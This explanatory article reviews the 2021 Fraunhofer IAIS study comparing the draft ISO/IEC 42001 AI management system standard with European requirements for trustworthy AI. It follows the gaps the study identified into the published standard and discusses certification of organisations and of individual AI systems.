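# Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence: the 2021 Fraunhofer IAIS study of the draft ISO/IEC 42001

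## What the study is and which documents it compared

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set objectives, pursue them and check the results; an AI management system applies these to developing, providing or using AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued the standard in December 2023. In 2021, when it was still an unpublished working draft, six researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for AI and data analysis, examined how far it could help companies develop and use AI in a trustworthy way. They hold that trustworthy AI requires controlling AI's particular risks, such as training data manipulated by an attacker or discrimination that a system picks up from its data. Their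 study of about 60 pages, *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz et al., 2021), compares the draft with three European documents that set out requirements for trustworthy AI.

The study called the draft standard "an important and adequate step". It found that the draft covered almost all the technical requirements in the three documents, in the sense that an organisation following it would set up processes for dealing with them. According to the study, following the draft should also make it easier to comply with the EU's coming law on AI. But the study identified some gaps and noted that the draft did not formally describe the quality management system that the law would require. It also concluded that a certified management system is not enough to assure that a particular AI system is trustworthy.

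### Authors, sponsor and access to the draft

Michael Mock, Anna Schmitz, Linara Adilova, Daniel Becker, Armin B. Cremers and Maximilian Poretschkin wrote the study. Microsoft commissioned and paid for it, according to the foreword and Fraunhofer IAIS's press release, *AI Management Systems promote Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft sells AI services through its cloud, so two of the documents compared, the EU law and a German catalogue for AI cloud services, affect its business. It stands to gain if a flexible international standard comes to count as good evidence of compliance. This doesn't show that Microsoft influenced the findings, but it is a reason to give more weight to the detailed comparison, which lists what each document contains on each topic, than to overall verdicts such as the one that the draft left organisations "sufficient flexibility".

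In 2021, readers could check only part of even the detailed comparison. The three European documents were public, but the draft standard was not, so readers had to rely on the study's paraphrase of it. Fraunhofer IAIS could read the draft because it belonged to the German mirror committee, the national group that follows and contributes to the international work on AI standards. *Foundational standards*, a page by the German standards institute DIN, identifies this committee as the national counterpart of the working group that drafted ISO/IEC 42001. The committee's deputy chair, Höhndorf (2023), writes in *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* that its task is to settle the German position and bring it into the international committee, where each country has one vote.

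So the institute was assessing a text that its own committee could help to change. The institute's influence was probably small, since the committee had more than 100 experts by late 2022, but the seat gave the authors early knowledge of the text and a channel for their recommendations. The study describes an early stage of the standard, so its findings may not hold for the published version. A working draft is followed by a committee draft, a draft international standard and usually a final draft, and Höhndorf listed ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft international standard in May 2023.

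The press release also mentions Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI"), a project that develops test criteria, methods and tools for AI systems. Fraunhofer IAIS leads the project, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia funds it, and according to DIN's *Certified AI* it runs from March 2021 to December 2026. The institute cites its leadership of the project as expertise that enabled its researchers to evaluate the draft standard, but it does not present the study as a product of the project. *Studies and white papers*, the institute's list of publications, describes the study as a Microsoft commission and names no project, though it credits Zertifizierte KI in the entry for a later white paper on foundation models.

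Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote and published one of the comparison documents, the catalogue for AI cloud services. It also signed a cooperation agreement on AI certification with Fraunhofer IAIS, and Zertifizierte KI was the first large project under that agreement. The technical half of the comparison takes its structure from the institute's audit catalogue, a guide to assessing individual AI systems. The study's six authors all helped write the catalogue's English edition, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues' *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The study is best read as a well-informed assessment by insiders who were building the German approach to testing AI.

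### How management system standards work

ISO published its first management system standard, ISO 9001 on quality, in 1987, and there are now more than 60. Mock and colleagues use one of these, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, as their model for AI. It is meant to protect an organisation's information from attacks, errors, technical weaknesses and natural damage.

ISO's management system standards share a common ten-part structure. The first three parts give the scope, the references to other standards and the definitions. The substance is in the other seven, and a company applying ISO/IEC 27001 would work through them roughly like this:

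- **Context of the organisation:** it finds out what customers, authorities and others expect of its information security, and decides which parts of the business the system will cover.
- **Leadership:** top management commits itself to a policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Planning:** the company assesses its risks, sets objectives (measurable ones, where possible) and chooses measures.
- **Support:** it provides competent staff, equipment and documentation.
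- **Operation:** it puts the measures into practice, from encryption and access control down to screen locks.
- **Performance evaluation:** it audits itself at planned intervals, and management reviews the results.
- **Improvement:** it corrects what has gone wrong and adjusts the system.

Because management system standards share the same structure, a company that already runs a management system for security can extend it to AI instead of building a second one.

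The study describes these standards as "not value-based". They set out how an organisation should choose its objectives and follow them up, but largely leave the choice to the organisation, based on its own situation and what others expect of it. This causes little trouble for quality or security, since a company usually wants good products and safe data anyway. It is more of a problem for AI, because the people a system may harm, such as rejected job applicants, are often not the company's customers, and the company's own objectives may not include protecting them. A comparison with documents that do take a position on values was therefore worth making.

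ISO distinguishes two types of management system standard. Type A standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, contain requirements, and an independent body can certify that an organisation meets them. Type B standards offer guidance on setting up or running a system and cannot be used for certification.

A type A standard does not prescribe in detail how to meet its requirements, because that depends on the organisation. Much of the practical advice is in an annex that lists controls, which are measures an organisation can choose from to treat its risks. The edition of ISO/IEC 27001 that Mock and colleagues discuss has 114 controls. Its main text requires a company to assess and treat its security risks, and encryption is one control the company may then choose. Every organisation that wants the certificate must meet the requirements, but how binding a control is depends on the risks the organisation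 has identified and on how the certification body treats the annex.

### The draft standard in outline

The draft standard followed the same pattern, with requirements in the main text and controls in Annex A, and it addressed organisations of any type and size that provide or use AI. As Mock and colleagues summarise the main text, an organisation first identifies everyone with a role in an AI system, including developers, users and partners such as data suppliers, and works out what they need. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns resources. The organisation then assesses the risks of its AI systems, documents the assessment and finds a control for each risk. It also sets objectives for its AI, for which Annex B gave examples including fairness, safety, privacy, robustness, transparency and the quality of training data. The main text also sets requirements for staff competence,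 documentation and regular audits.

Most of the AI-specific content was in the draft standard's controls. One group covered the resources an organisation should have available, including computing power, data, and people such as data scientists, specialists in human oversight, and researchers in ethics and society. Another group covered the system's life cycle. Developers were to document their design choices, such as the learning method and the data, and set criteria for testing. Once the system was in operation, the organisation was to log the system's activity and watch for errors, falling performance and concept drift, in which the relationships the model has learned no longer match the world. Further controls covered the quality and origin of data, the use of AI bought from others, the division of responsibility between suppliers and customers, and attacks specific to AI.

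The impact assessment was the control that set the draft standard apart from other management system standards. It was to examine how an AI system may affect individuals and society as well as the organisation itself. For individuals, it was to cover matters such as privacy, fairness and safety; for society, the environment, public health, culture and values. It was the main part of the draft standard concerned with people outside the organisation, and so the main answer to the worry that companies would manage AI only for their own ends.

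### The three comparison documents

The oldest of the three came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society whom the European Commission convened in June 2018. In its ethics guidelines of April 2019 the group set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
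4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

In July 2020, after a consultation that included fifty interviews with companies, the HLEG turned its requirements into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations. The group also asked companies to examine the effects on fundamental rights before starting the questionnaire. It did not specify what measures an organisation should take to meet each requirement, or to what extent the organisation should meet it.

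The second document is the Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which, unlike the HLEG's list, was meant to become binding law. It sorted AI systems by the danger they posed to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It prohibited some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Most of its obligations fell on "high-risk" systems, which included both AI in products like medical devices and stand-alone systems for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. These systems had to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their providers had to manage risks throughout a system's life, show that it conformed to the rules before placing it on the market, and keep monitoring it after sale. For most stand-alone systems, providers could do the conformity check themselves.

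The BSI published the third, the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), in February 2021. It is narrower than the other two because it applies only to AI services that run in the cloud. It builds on an older BSI catalogue for cloud security, which a provider must satisfy first. It is also the most concrete of the three. For example, a provider must test its models with purpose-built attacks and report on their performance at least once a quarter. Mock and colleagues write that the criteria fall into eight areas but name seven: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The eighth is presumably the preliminary criteria, which refer back to the older catalogue.

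The three documents differ in legal force and scope and do not use terms consistently, but they raise much the same technical issues. None of them sets a metric and a target value for deciding whether a given system is, for example, fair enough, because the right value depends on what the system is for. An organisation has to work out that value for itself, which is one reason to have a management system.

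All three are also European, and one is purely German, whereas the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 includes the United States, China, India and Japan. The comparison therefore shows how well the draft standard suited European expectations, but it shows little about how well the draft would work elsewhere. The authors were aware of this and suggested that the standard also refer to globally accepted goals, such as the United Nations' sustainability goals.

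### Product and organisational perspectives

Mock and colleagues organise the study around two perspectives. The product perspective covers an AI system's properties and the risks that arise from how it functions. The organisational perspective covers the structures, roles and processes of whoever is responsible for the system.

One of the study's examples is a system that keeps learning after release. Its developer may test it thoroughly and find that it meets every technical requirement. Some months later, it may have learned to behave wrongly because the incoming data changed or somebody fed it manipulated examples. The original test was sound, but it covered only the system as it was at the time. The organisation therefore has to appoint and train someone to monitor the system's performance and reassess the risks when its surroundings change, and give that person the authority to intervene.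 Monitoring is useful only if the developers have built the system to produce the necessary measurements.

Components from other companies create a similar problem. Many organisations build their AI systems on cloud services for tasks such as translation or speech recognition, so the quality of the whole system depends on a part they cannot fully inspect. Technical testing alone is not enough, so they also need to decide who is responsible for each part and get enough information from the provider to judge the risk.

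Mock and colleagues divided their comparison into two halves. The first covers organisational processes, namely risk management, resources, accountability and data governance. The second covers six technical dimensions (reliability, safety and security, data protection, transparency, human oversight and fairness), together with trade-offs between them and monitoring after release. A management system standard belongs to the organisational side, even when the results concern technical dimensions. When Mock and colleagues report that the draft standard covered robustness, they mean that an organisation using it would have a process for dealing with robustness, but not necessarily a robust AI system.

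## Comparing the draft standard with the requirements for trustworthy AI

Mock and colleagues set out their comparison in 13 tables. Four cover organisational processes, seven cover the six technical dimensions (reliability has two), one covers trade-offs, and one covers monitoring after release. Each table has a row for each document, listing in short phrases what it contains on the topic. Mock and colleagues also define each topic and comment on the differences in prose.

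The study marks whether each entry in the draft standard's rows comes from the main text or from the controls, because only the main text binds every organisation that seeks certification. Main-text entries appear in only four tables: resources, accountability, human oversight and monitoring. In eight other tables the draft standard's row lists only controls, and in the table on trade-offs it is empty.

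### One table, row by row

The table on robustness, error handling and uncertainty contains two of the gaps that the study found. Robustness means that a system still works when something such as sensor noise slightly disturbs its input. Error handling means catching inputs that the system cannot process sensibly, before they do damage. Uncertainty concerns how likely a given output is to be wrong.

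In the HLEG's row, a system should work properly with a range of inputs and in changing situations. It should also indicate how likely errors are, and the organisation should have a procedure for results in which the system has low confidence. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays might send those with low-confidence results to a radiologist.

The row for the proposed AI Act lists requirements for consistent performance throughout the system's life, resilience to errors and faults, and measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause serious mistakes. It has no entry on uncertainty.

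The AIC4's row has the most concrete requirements. A provider has to attack its own model and training process with manipulated data, monitor users' requests to detect malicious ones, and include confidence levels in its performance requirements.

The draft standard's row lists "robustness" as an optional objective and deliberately feeding in faulty data as a possible part of performance tests. Its entry for error handling lists processes for responding to failures, repairing them and updating the system, while its entry for uncertainty is empty. A company that adopted all these controls would have known what to do after a failure, but it would not have had to look for malicious inputs or decide what to do with doubtful results, the measures that can stop an error before it reaches anyone.

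### Strengths and gaps

The draft standard did best on resources and accountability, the two topics closest to ordinary management. On resources, the AI Act and AIC4 rows have one entry each, and the HLEG row has three: a data protection officer, hiring from diverse backgrounds, and internal audits. The draft standard required organisations to work out what resources their AI objectives needed and to make sure their staff were competent. On accountability, it had controls for assigning responsibility for development, performance, security, privacy and human oversight. Other controls covered the division of responsibility among the organisation, its suppliers, partners and customers.

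The praise for accountability is fair with respect to a company's internal organisation. But the HLEG's idea of accountability also includes redress, meaning that people harmed by a system should have an accessible way of getting the harm put right. The draft standard's row has no entry on redress, and Mock and colleagues do not count this as a gap.

Besides uncertainty and malicious inputs, they name three gaps:

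- **Trade-offs.** A more accurate model may be harder to explain, and disclosing more about a model may help attackers. The HLEG and the Commission wanted organisations to document how they decide such conflicts. The draft standard did not mention them.
- **Record-keeping.** The draft standard had controls for documenting data, design, testing and deployment, but according to the study it did not explicitly mention logs of what a system does in operation. Without logs, an investigator may learn how a company built a system but not what happened on the day it failed.
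- **Missing impacts.** The HLEG wanted organisations to consider effects on fundamental rights, democracy, work and skills. The draft standard's impact assessment covered most other effects on people and society, but not these.

The study also makes smaller suggestions, such as checking security, safety and data quality continuously after release. Its concluding recommendations repeat the points on uncertainty, malicious inputs and record-keeping but leave out trade-offs, the one topic on which the draft standard had no text.

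### Different definitions of risk

Two organisations can follow the same risk management steps and reach opposite decisions if they mean different things by "risk". ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The HLEG and the Commission mainly mean harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The AIC4 uses the word for incidents such as a data leak, an attack or bias, without specifying who suffers from them. The draft standard shortened the ISO 31000 definition to "effect of uncertainty", which removed the focus on the organisation's objectives but did not specify whose losses count.

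Mock and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example they call exaggerated. A provider that wants to maximise profit finds that its AI system could discriminate against users, and that it would have to compensate them if it did. If paying is cheaper than fixing the system, the provider budgets for compensation and leaves the system as it is.

The study gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a recruitment tool unfairly rejects 200 applicants a year for three years, or 600 in all. If one in ten obtains compensation of €10,000, the provider expects to pay 60 applicants a total of €600,000. Collecting better data, retraining the model and testing it again would cost €900,000. The provider therefore saves €300,000 by not fixing the tool, and 540 applicants get nothing. The fix would save the provider money only if more than 90 applicants, or 15%, obtained compensation.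 But if the provider valued the harm to every applicant at €10,000, the total would be €6 million, and the fix would be worth its cost.

This provider has identified a risk, analysed it and chosen a treatment, so by its own definition it has managed the risk successfully. But its calculation includes only the losses it has to pay for itself. The HLEG and the Commission want risk management to prevent the discrimination, whatever that costs the provider.

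The draft standard's main safeguard against this was the impact assessment, which was to consider bias and the affected demographic groups and to inform risk management. The provider would then have to record the 600 people its tool treats unfairly as well as the 60 claims it expects. The draft standard also suggested fairness as an objective, and a provider that adopted it could no longer treat discrimination as just an expense. But both safeguards depended on the provider. The impact assessment was among the controls, the fairness objective was optional, and the provider still decided how much harm to accept.

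### How much "coverage" meant

Mock and colleagues concluded that the draft standard covered the technical dimensions, meaning that organisations would have processes for them. Their tables support this conclusion better for some dimensions than for others.

The draft standard covered reliability under normal conditions well. Its controls had organisations define test methods, test data, metrics and release criteria, and check that a system met the criteria before deployment. An auditor can examine whether a company does this. The draft covered the protection of business data, such as trade secrets or the model itself, much less well, only listing "privacy and security" as a possible objective.

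The transparency table has separate columns for users and experts, because a rejected loan applicant and an engineer tracing a fault need different explanations. Yet both columns list the same entries for the draft standard: transparency as an objective for development, transparency and explainability as an objective for managing risks, and advice to understand how the use of data affects both. On robustness, "Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" notes that the draft standard had no concrete control apart from testing. The study sets no threshold for how much a document must contain on a topic to cover it, so naming an objective can count as coverage just as a full testing process does. The verdict is accurate if it means that the draft standard mentioned nearly every technical topic, but too generous if it means that a company following the draft would have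 known what to do about each of them.

Some entries match in wording more than in substance. In the table on human oversight, the HLEG requirement is that organisations inform and train workers affected by an AI system, while the draft standard's is that they ensure workers are competent. But the draft's requirement seems to be the one listed in the resources table, which covers people whose work affects the AI's performance. If so, a warehouse could meet it by training the engineers who run its scheduling software, without telling the packers anything about the software.

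The comparison has no separate table for the HLEG's sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being, because its technical tables follow the six dimensions of the institute's audit catalogue. The study covers effects on society and the environment under risk management, and the duty to inform and train workers under human oversight. The HLEG also wanted organisations to reduce a system's environmental impact throughout its life cycle and supply chain, and to counter the loss of workers' skills. A separate table would have made it much easier to see how little the draft standard had on work and skills, which the study mentions only in passing.

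The study contradicts itself on record-keeping. Its overview of the draft standard says that an organisation has to log a system's operation, and introduces this requirement with "most importantly". But the transparency chapter says that the draft does not explicitly mention logging, and the conclusions recommend giving record-keeping more attention. Perhaps the overview paraphrased a control on monitoring too freely. Readers in 2021 could not check this because the draft was unpublished.

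Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2022), in *Comparison and analysis of 3 Key AI documents*, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with ALTAI and the proposed AI Act by describing the activities in each document in a common vocabulary. They released the result as a machine-readable graph that other researchers can correct and extend, which makes each match easier to check. The comparison covers only the texts, so it cannot show how organisations behave.

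### What became of the gaps

Readers can check what became of the gaps by consulting the published standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Its text is still current in 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) adopts it without deviations, and the 2026 European edition also uses the 2023 text.

The biggest change is that the impact assessment is now a main requirement. An organisation must define a process for assessing how its AI systems may affect individuals, groups and societies, both in their intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. The draft standard had left open whether the impact assessment was part of risk assessment or separate, and Mock and colleagues had recommended explaining how the two relate. The published standard does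 so, though it is impossible to tell whether their recommendation had any influence. Its impact assessment also covers only effects on people and societies, whereas the draft had included effects on the organisation.

The definition of risk is still "effect of uncertainty". A note explains that each organisation should first adopt a view of risk suited to its context, so the study's concern about ambiguity still applies. But the rules on risk assessment now limit its effect, because an organisation has to assess the potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, whatever view of risk it adopts.

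In the recruitment example, the provider could therefore no longer leave the 600 applicants out of its analysis. It could still decide to do nothing for them, because under the ISO/IEC text an organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and its management approves the remaining risks. The main obstacle would be the AI policy, which must commit the organisation to "meet applicable requirements". A plan to keep discriminating and pay compensation is hard to reconcile with that commitment if the law forbids discrimination in hiring. Without such a law, the published standard would require the provider to document the harm but would not clearly oblige it to stop.

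A control on event logs closes the gap on record-keeping. The control, reproduced in Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*, requires an organisation to determine in which phases of a system's life to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. Event logs also appear in the summary of the controls in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The control does not specify exactly what to record. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a separate standard on logging, specifies what to log and which events, such as software errors, should trigger an entry.

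Event logging is a control, so an organisation may leave it out, but it would have to give an auditor a reason. The ISO/IEC text requires every organisation to compare its controls with those in Annex A and to produce a "statement of applicability" that justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

Neither uncertainty nor malicious inputs appear in the main requirements on planning and risk. The University of Edinburgh lecture *Implementation of 42001* lists life-cycle controls for requirements, design, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, documentation, and event logging. Low-confidence results and malicious inputs are at best details under one of these headings. The lecture also points out that the controls place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined, much as the study found of the draft standard.

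The planning requirements do not oblige an organisation to record trade-offs, such as those between accuracy and explainability. The introduction to the published standard does mention a balance, but between governance and innovation. Standards and laws more generally seem to leave such conflicts to the organisations that face them. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents on accountability for applications built on large language models. They identified five structural tensions that none of the instruments they surveyed, including ISO/IEC 42001, resolves. This is only indirect evidence, because their subject is broader than the technical trade-offs in the study.

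The new requirement on impact assessment is broad enough to cover the missing impacts on fundamental rights, democracy, work and skills, but it does not name them. Any more specific instructions have to come from the controls on impact assessment and their accompanying guidance. The main text now also requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it, but this is much less than the HLEG's request to assess and reduce the environmental impact of each AI system.

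The published standard lists potential AI objectives in Annex C, which is informative and so contains no requirements. An organisation must set AI objectives, but it does not have to choose any particular one from the list.

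## Certifying an organisation and certifying an AI system

A company makes a declaration when it states that its own AI meets a standard. Certification is the same statement made by an independent body, and accreditation is an authority's confirmation that this body is competent and impartial. Mock and colleagues take these terms from ISO/IEC 17000, which adds that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. They discuss how to certify an organisation's management system and a single AI system, and they expect the AI system to be much harder to certify.

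### The procedure for organisations

Their model is the BSI's scheme for information security, which certifies management systems under ISO/IEC 27001:

1. The company applies to the BSI and submits the documents that the scheme requires.
2. If the BSI accepts the application, an auditor reviews the company's documents.
3. The auditor then visits the company to check that the measures in the documents exist in practice and that they are adequate, correct and effective.
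4. The auditor sends the BSI a report, whose format and content the BSI prescribes in detail.
5. The BSI decides, on the basis of the report, whether to issue a certificate.
6. The certificate is valid for three years, provided that the company passes a control audit every year.

The BSI bases its certification decisions on reports by outside auditors, so it needs those reports to be comparable. It therefore prescribes their format and accepts only auditors it has certified for the task.

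Mock and colleagues gave three reasons why AI management systems could follow the same procedure. First, the draft standard had the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001. Second, certification bodies had decades of experience with management systems, and a general standard for such bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, already covered their competence and independence. Third, the controls seemed detailed enough to turn into criteria that an auditor could check. The third reason is the weakest, because the draft contained little on topics such as transparency.

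In 2021, no certification scheme yet turned the draft standard's abstract requirements into observable criteria. Nobody had defined what an auditor of AI management systems should know, or what accreditation bodies should require of certifiers beyond the general standard. Mock and colleagues expected the scheme and these requirements to develop much as they had for older standards, and recommended working with regulators and certification bodies on a scheme.

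### Rules for the certifiers

ISO (2025) supplied most of the missing rules in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under the final draft of that standard, a certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under any name. It must also define what its staff need to know about AI methods, AI law and the client's business. According to the draft, one person may not have all these skills, so certifiers typically appoint a group.

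The final draft also has rules on how long an audit should take. Certifiers start from the number of people involved in the life cycle of the organisation's AI, then adjust for other factors. This suits a management audit, where more staff means more interviews and records. But a team of ten can build a recruitment tool that screens a million applicants, and in that case the audit can be thorough only if the adjustments allow enough time.

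Certification began before these rules existed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Accreditation has since spread. By March 2026 the British Standards Institution (unrelated to the German BSI) had accreditation from British, Dutch and American bodies. The American body, ANAB, has also accredited the German certifier DQS and TRECCERT. TRECCERT certifies individual auditors, so certifiers can now ask auditors for a recognised personal qualification.

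The resulting procedure is close to the one Mock and colleagues expected. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), certificates typically run for three years, with annual surveillance audits. For example, the certificate of the Danish company Auditdata (2026) shows that the on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, the certifier decided a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by April 2027.

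The same certificate shows why a customer should read the scope. It covers Auditdata's use of AI to support software development and product improvement, in consulting and in internal processes. Somebody who saw only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" might assume that an auditor had tested the AI in a product. To prevent this misunderstanding, the certificate states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

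### Who holds certificates

There is no official worldwide count of certified organisations. NovelVista, a training company, reports industry estimates of about 350 by mid-2026, and Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release about the company's own certificate, puts the number below 400 in October. Both companies have a commercial interest in the standard, and their figures may come from the same source. Even a number several times higher would be small compared with the 96,709 information security certificates listed in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

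Most of the certificate holders that have announced themselves sell to other companies. AWS's certificate covers Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 without findings. Other holders include G-P (2026), which handles international hiring and employment, and the Isle of Man technology group Dynascale, which makes AI and workforce management software. Microsoft, the study's sponsor, also appears to hold a certificate. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an anonymous tracking site, lists the certificate's scope as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, with more products planned, but the site is weak evidence for the exact scope.

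Many holders already had another certificate or obtained one at the same time. IQ-EQ (2025) had certificates for information security and IT services before it added one for AI. Dynascale had one combined audit for AI and information security, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). These cases fit the study's point that a company can extend an existing management system to AI.

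Mock and colleagues also expected certificates to help companies win customers, which is clearly a motive. Aventra goes further, promising that clients can "entirely bypass" their months-long reviews of a supplier. A certificate can reasonably replace questions about whether the supplier has an AI policy and trained staff. But a client that also stops asking how well the product works is relying on the certificate for something the auditors did not examine.

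### The procedure for a single AI system

For AI systems themselves, Mock and colleagues propose the procedure in Fraunhofer IAIS's audit catalogue. The example below uses medical image recognition software, which the study mentions briefly, but the details are invented.

The developer first writes a profile of the system, stating its purpose, function and limits. This one looks for lung tumours in adults' chest scans and is not meant for children. The assessor then rates the protection need as low, intermediate or high in each of the six technical dimensions. The need is high for reliability, since a missed tumour can kill. It might be low for data protection if the hospital removes all identifying information first. Dimensions with a low rating need no further analysis.

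Each remaining dimension consists of several risk areas. Reliability, for example, has one risk area for performance on ordinary scans and another for performance on disturbed or unusual ones. The assessor analyses the risks in each area, based on where and how the hospital will use the software, and derives requirements from them. The people who develop, deploy or maintain the system then choose measures, document them and provide evidence, such as test results, that the measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

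Like the three European documents, the catalogue sets no minimum scores. If 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, software that never reports one classifies 990 scans correctly. It would pass a general requirement of 95% accuracy while missing every patient who needs treatment. A sensible requirement for this software would limit the share of tumours missed, and a different application would need a different measure. The developer therefore has to state which goals the system should reach, how to measure them and why they are adequate.

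The developer therefore sets its own pass mark, so the auditors need enough expertise to reject a bad one. For the medical example, Mock and colleagues suggest a team of three: an auditor trained in data science and engineering, another trained in management, and a radiologist. They do not say how the three would divide the work, but the data scientist could test the software on scans it has never seen. The radiologist could judge whether the targets make medical sense, which the other two could not confirm on their own. For instance, is missing one small tumour in twenty acceptable when a doctor also looks at every scan? The management auditor could check who would notice if the error rate rose after the hospital bought a new scanner, and whether that person could stop the software.

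Much more was missing for product certification than for management system certification. Mock and colleagues listed globally accepted standards, test laboratories and testing tools among the gaps. They also wanted rules on how much confidential data an auditor may see, and on what to do when part of a system belongs to a cloud provider that will not allow it to be inspected.

### Linking the two certificates

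Any test shows only how a system behaved when it was tested, and the system can change after release even if it doesn't keep learning. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers of language models change the models' weights and instructions, and their customers change the documents the models draw on. Continuous certification would solve this problem, but it was still a research topic in 2021, so Mock and colleagues settled for regular control audits.

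*Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* also proposed linking the product certificate to the management system. In one version, a company would need a certified management system before it could certify a particularly critical product, or the product certificate would be valid only as long as the management certificate was. In a milder version, a company with a certified management system would have its product audited less often, for example every two years instead of every year.

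The stricter version adds a safeguard, because a company that dismissed its monitoring staff and lost its management certificate would also lose its product certificate. The milder version removes a safeguard by skipping an audit, which is worthwhile only if the company's own monitoring finds the problems that audit would have found. A management audit cannot fully establish this, since it checks that monitoring takes place and may not show whether the company is measuring the right thing. The scopes of the two certificates also have to match. A certificate like Auditdata's, which covers AI used in software development, would be a poor reason to test an AI product less often.

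ISO has since adopted a modest form of the idea. The introduction to the published ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "to avoid double tests", so a product auditor can accept existing evidence about the organisation instead of collecting it again. The introduction does not require a management certificate for product certification or lengthen the intervals between product audits.

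### A trial of the catalogue

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used the audit catalogue for a complete assessment of a system that classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. In an earlier attempt, the team found faults they could not correct because nobody maintained the software any more. This time they rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They covered reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. Other dimensions also carried a medium risk, but the team lacked the time to examine them.

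| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Information on age, gender and race | none at first | for every image |

Confidence here is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. A model with no preference among the four emotions would give each of them 25%, so 27% is close to complete indecision. The entropy of 1.38 also indicates this. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and its maximum for four options is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). The existing documentation reported only accuracy, and the team discovered the problem when they tested the model itself.

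The improved model met the team's reliability targets, including a minimum accuracy of 60%. Accuracy was 70% for women and 66% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was just under 8 percentage points, which the team considered acceptable. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%. The team passed the model anyway because they could not find more training images of old people, who are not the installation's main audience. They said this problem would have to be solved before the model could be used for other purposes. The catalogue's requirements are meant to depend on the use, but this example also shows how much discretion assessors have when they judge their own system.

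Some of the improvement is also less clear than it looks, because the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images and can't be compared directly. The old model was very underconfident. If 79% is the improved model's average confidence over all test images, that model is somewhat overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time. This matters if anyone uses its confidence to decide when to trust it. The age and race labels came from another AI tool, so errors in those labels carry over into the fairness results.

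Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue is most useful as a guide during development, and that passing it does not amount to legal compliance. The trial supports the first point well, because the catalogue's questions made the team collect demographic data they had never had and led them to test more than accuracy. The trial is weaker evidence about certification, since the same people built the system, chose the targets and awarded the pass.

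### Does a certified organisation make trustworthy products?

Mock and colleagues hold that a certified management system helps make an AI system trustworthy, because trained staff with clear responsibilities are more likely to keep monitoring the AI system after the test. They consider it insufficient on its own, because an auditor can confirm that a company set a target and met it even if the target was too low.

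A certified company has to assess impacts, audit itself and correct its mistakes, so it should eventually find a bad target, but only if the failures show up in what it measures. The emotion recognition model had a documented accuracy figure, which a management auditor would probably have accepted as evidence of testing. No one would have found the model's indecision without testing for it.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, try to measure the difference between conforming to the standard and having strong safeguards. They broke the main text of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. For each question they recorded whether the operator conformed, then rated how mature the practice was, for example whether the operator monitored and improved it. About 90% of the entries conformed, but only 34% of those reached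 the high-assurance category. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. The results show that an organisation can pass nearly every question with practices that are too weak for a dangerous product. They don't measure how common this is among real certificate holders, because the researchers invented the company and wrote the rating rules.

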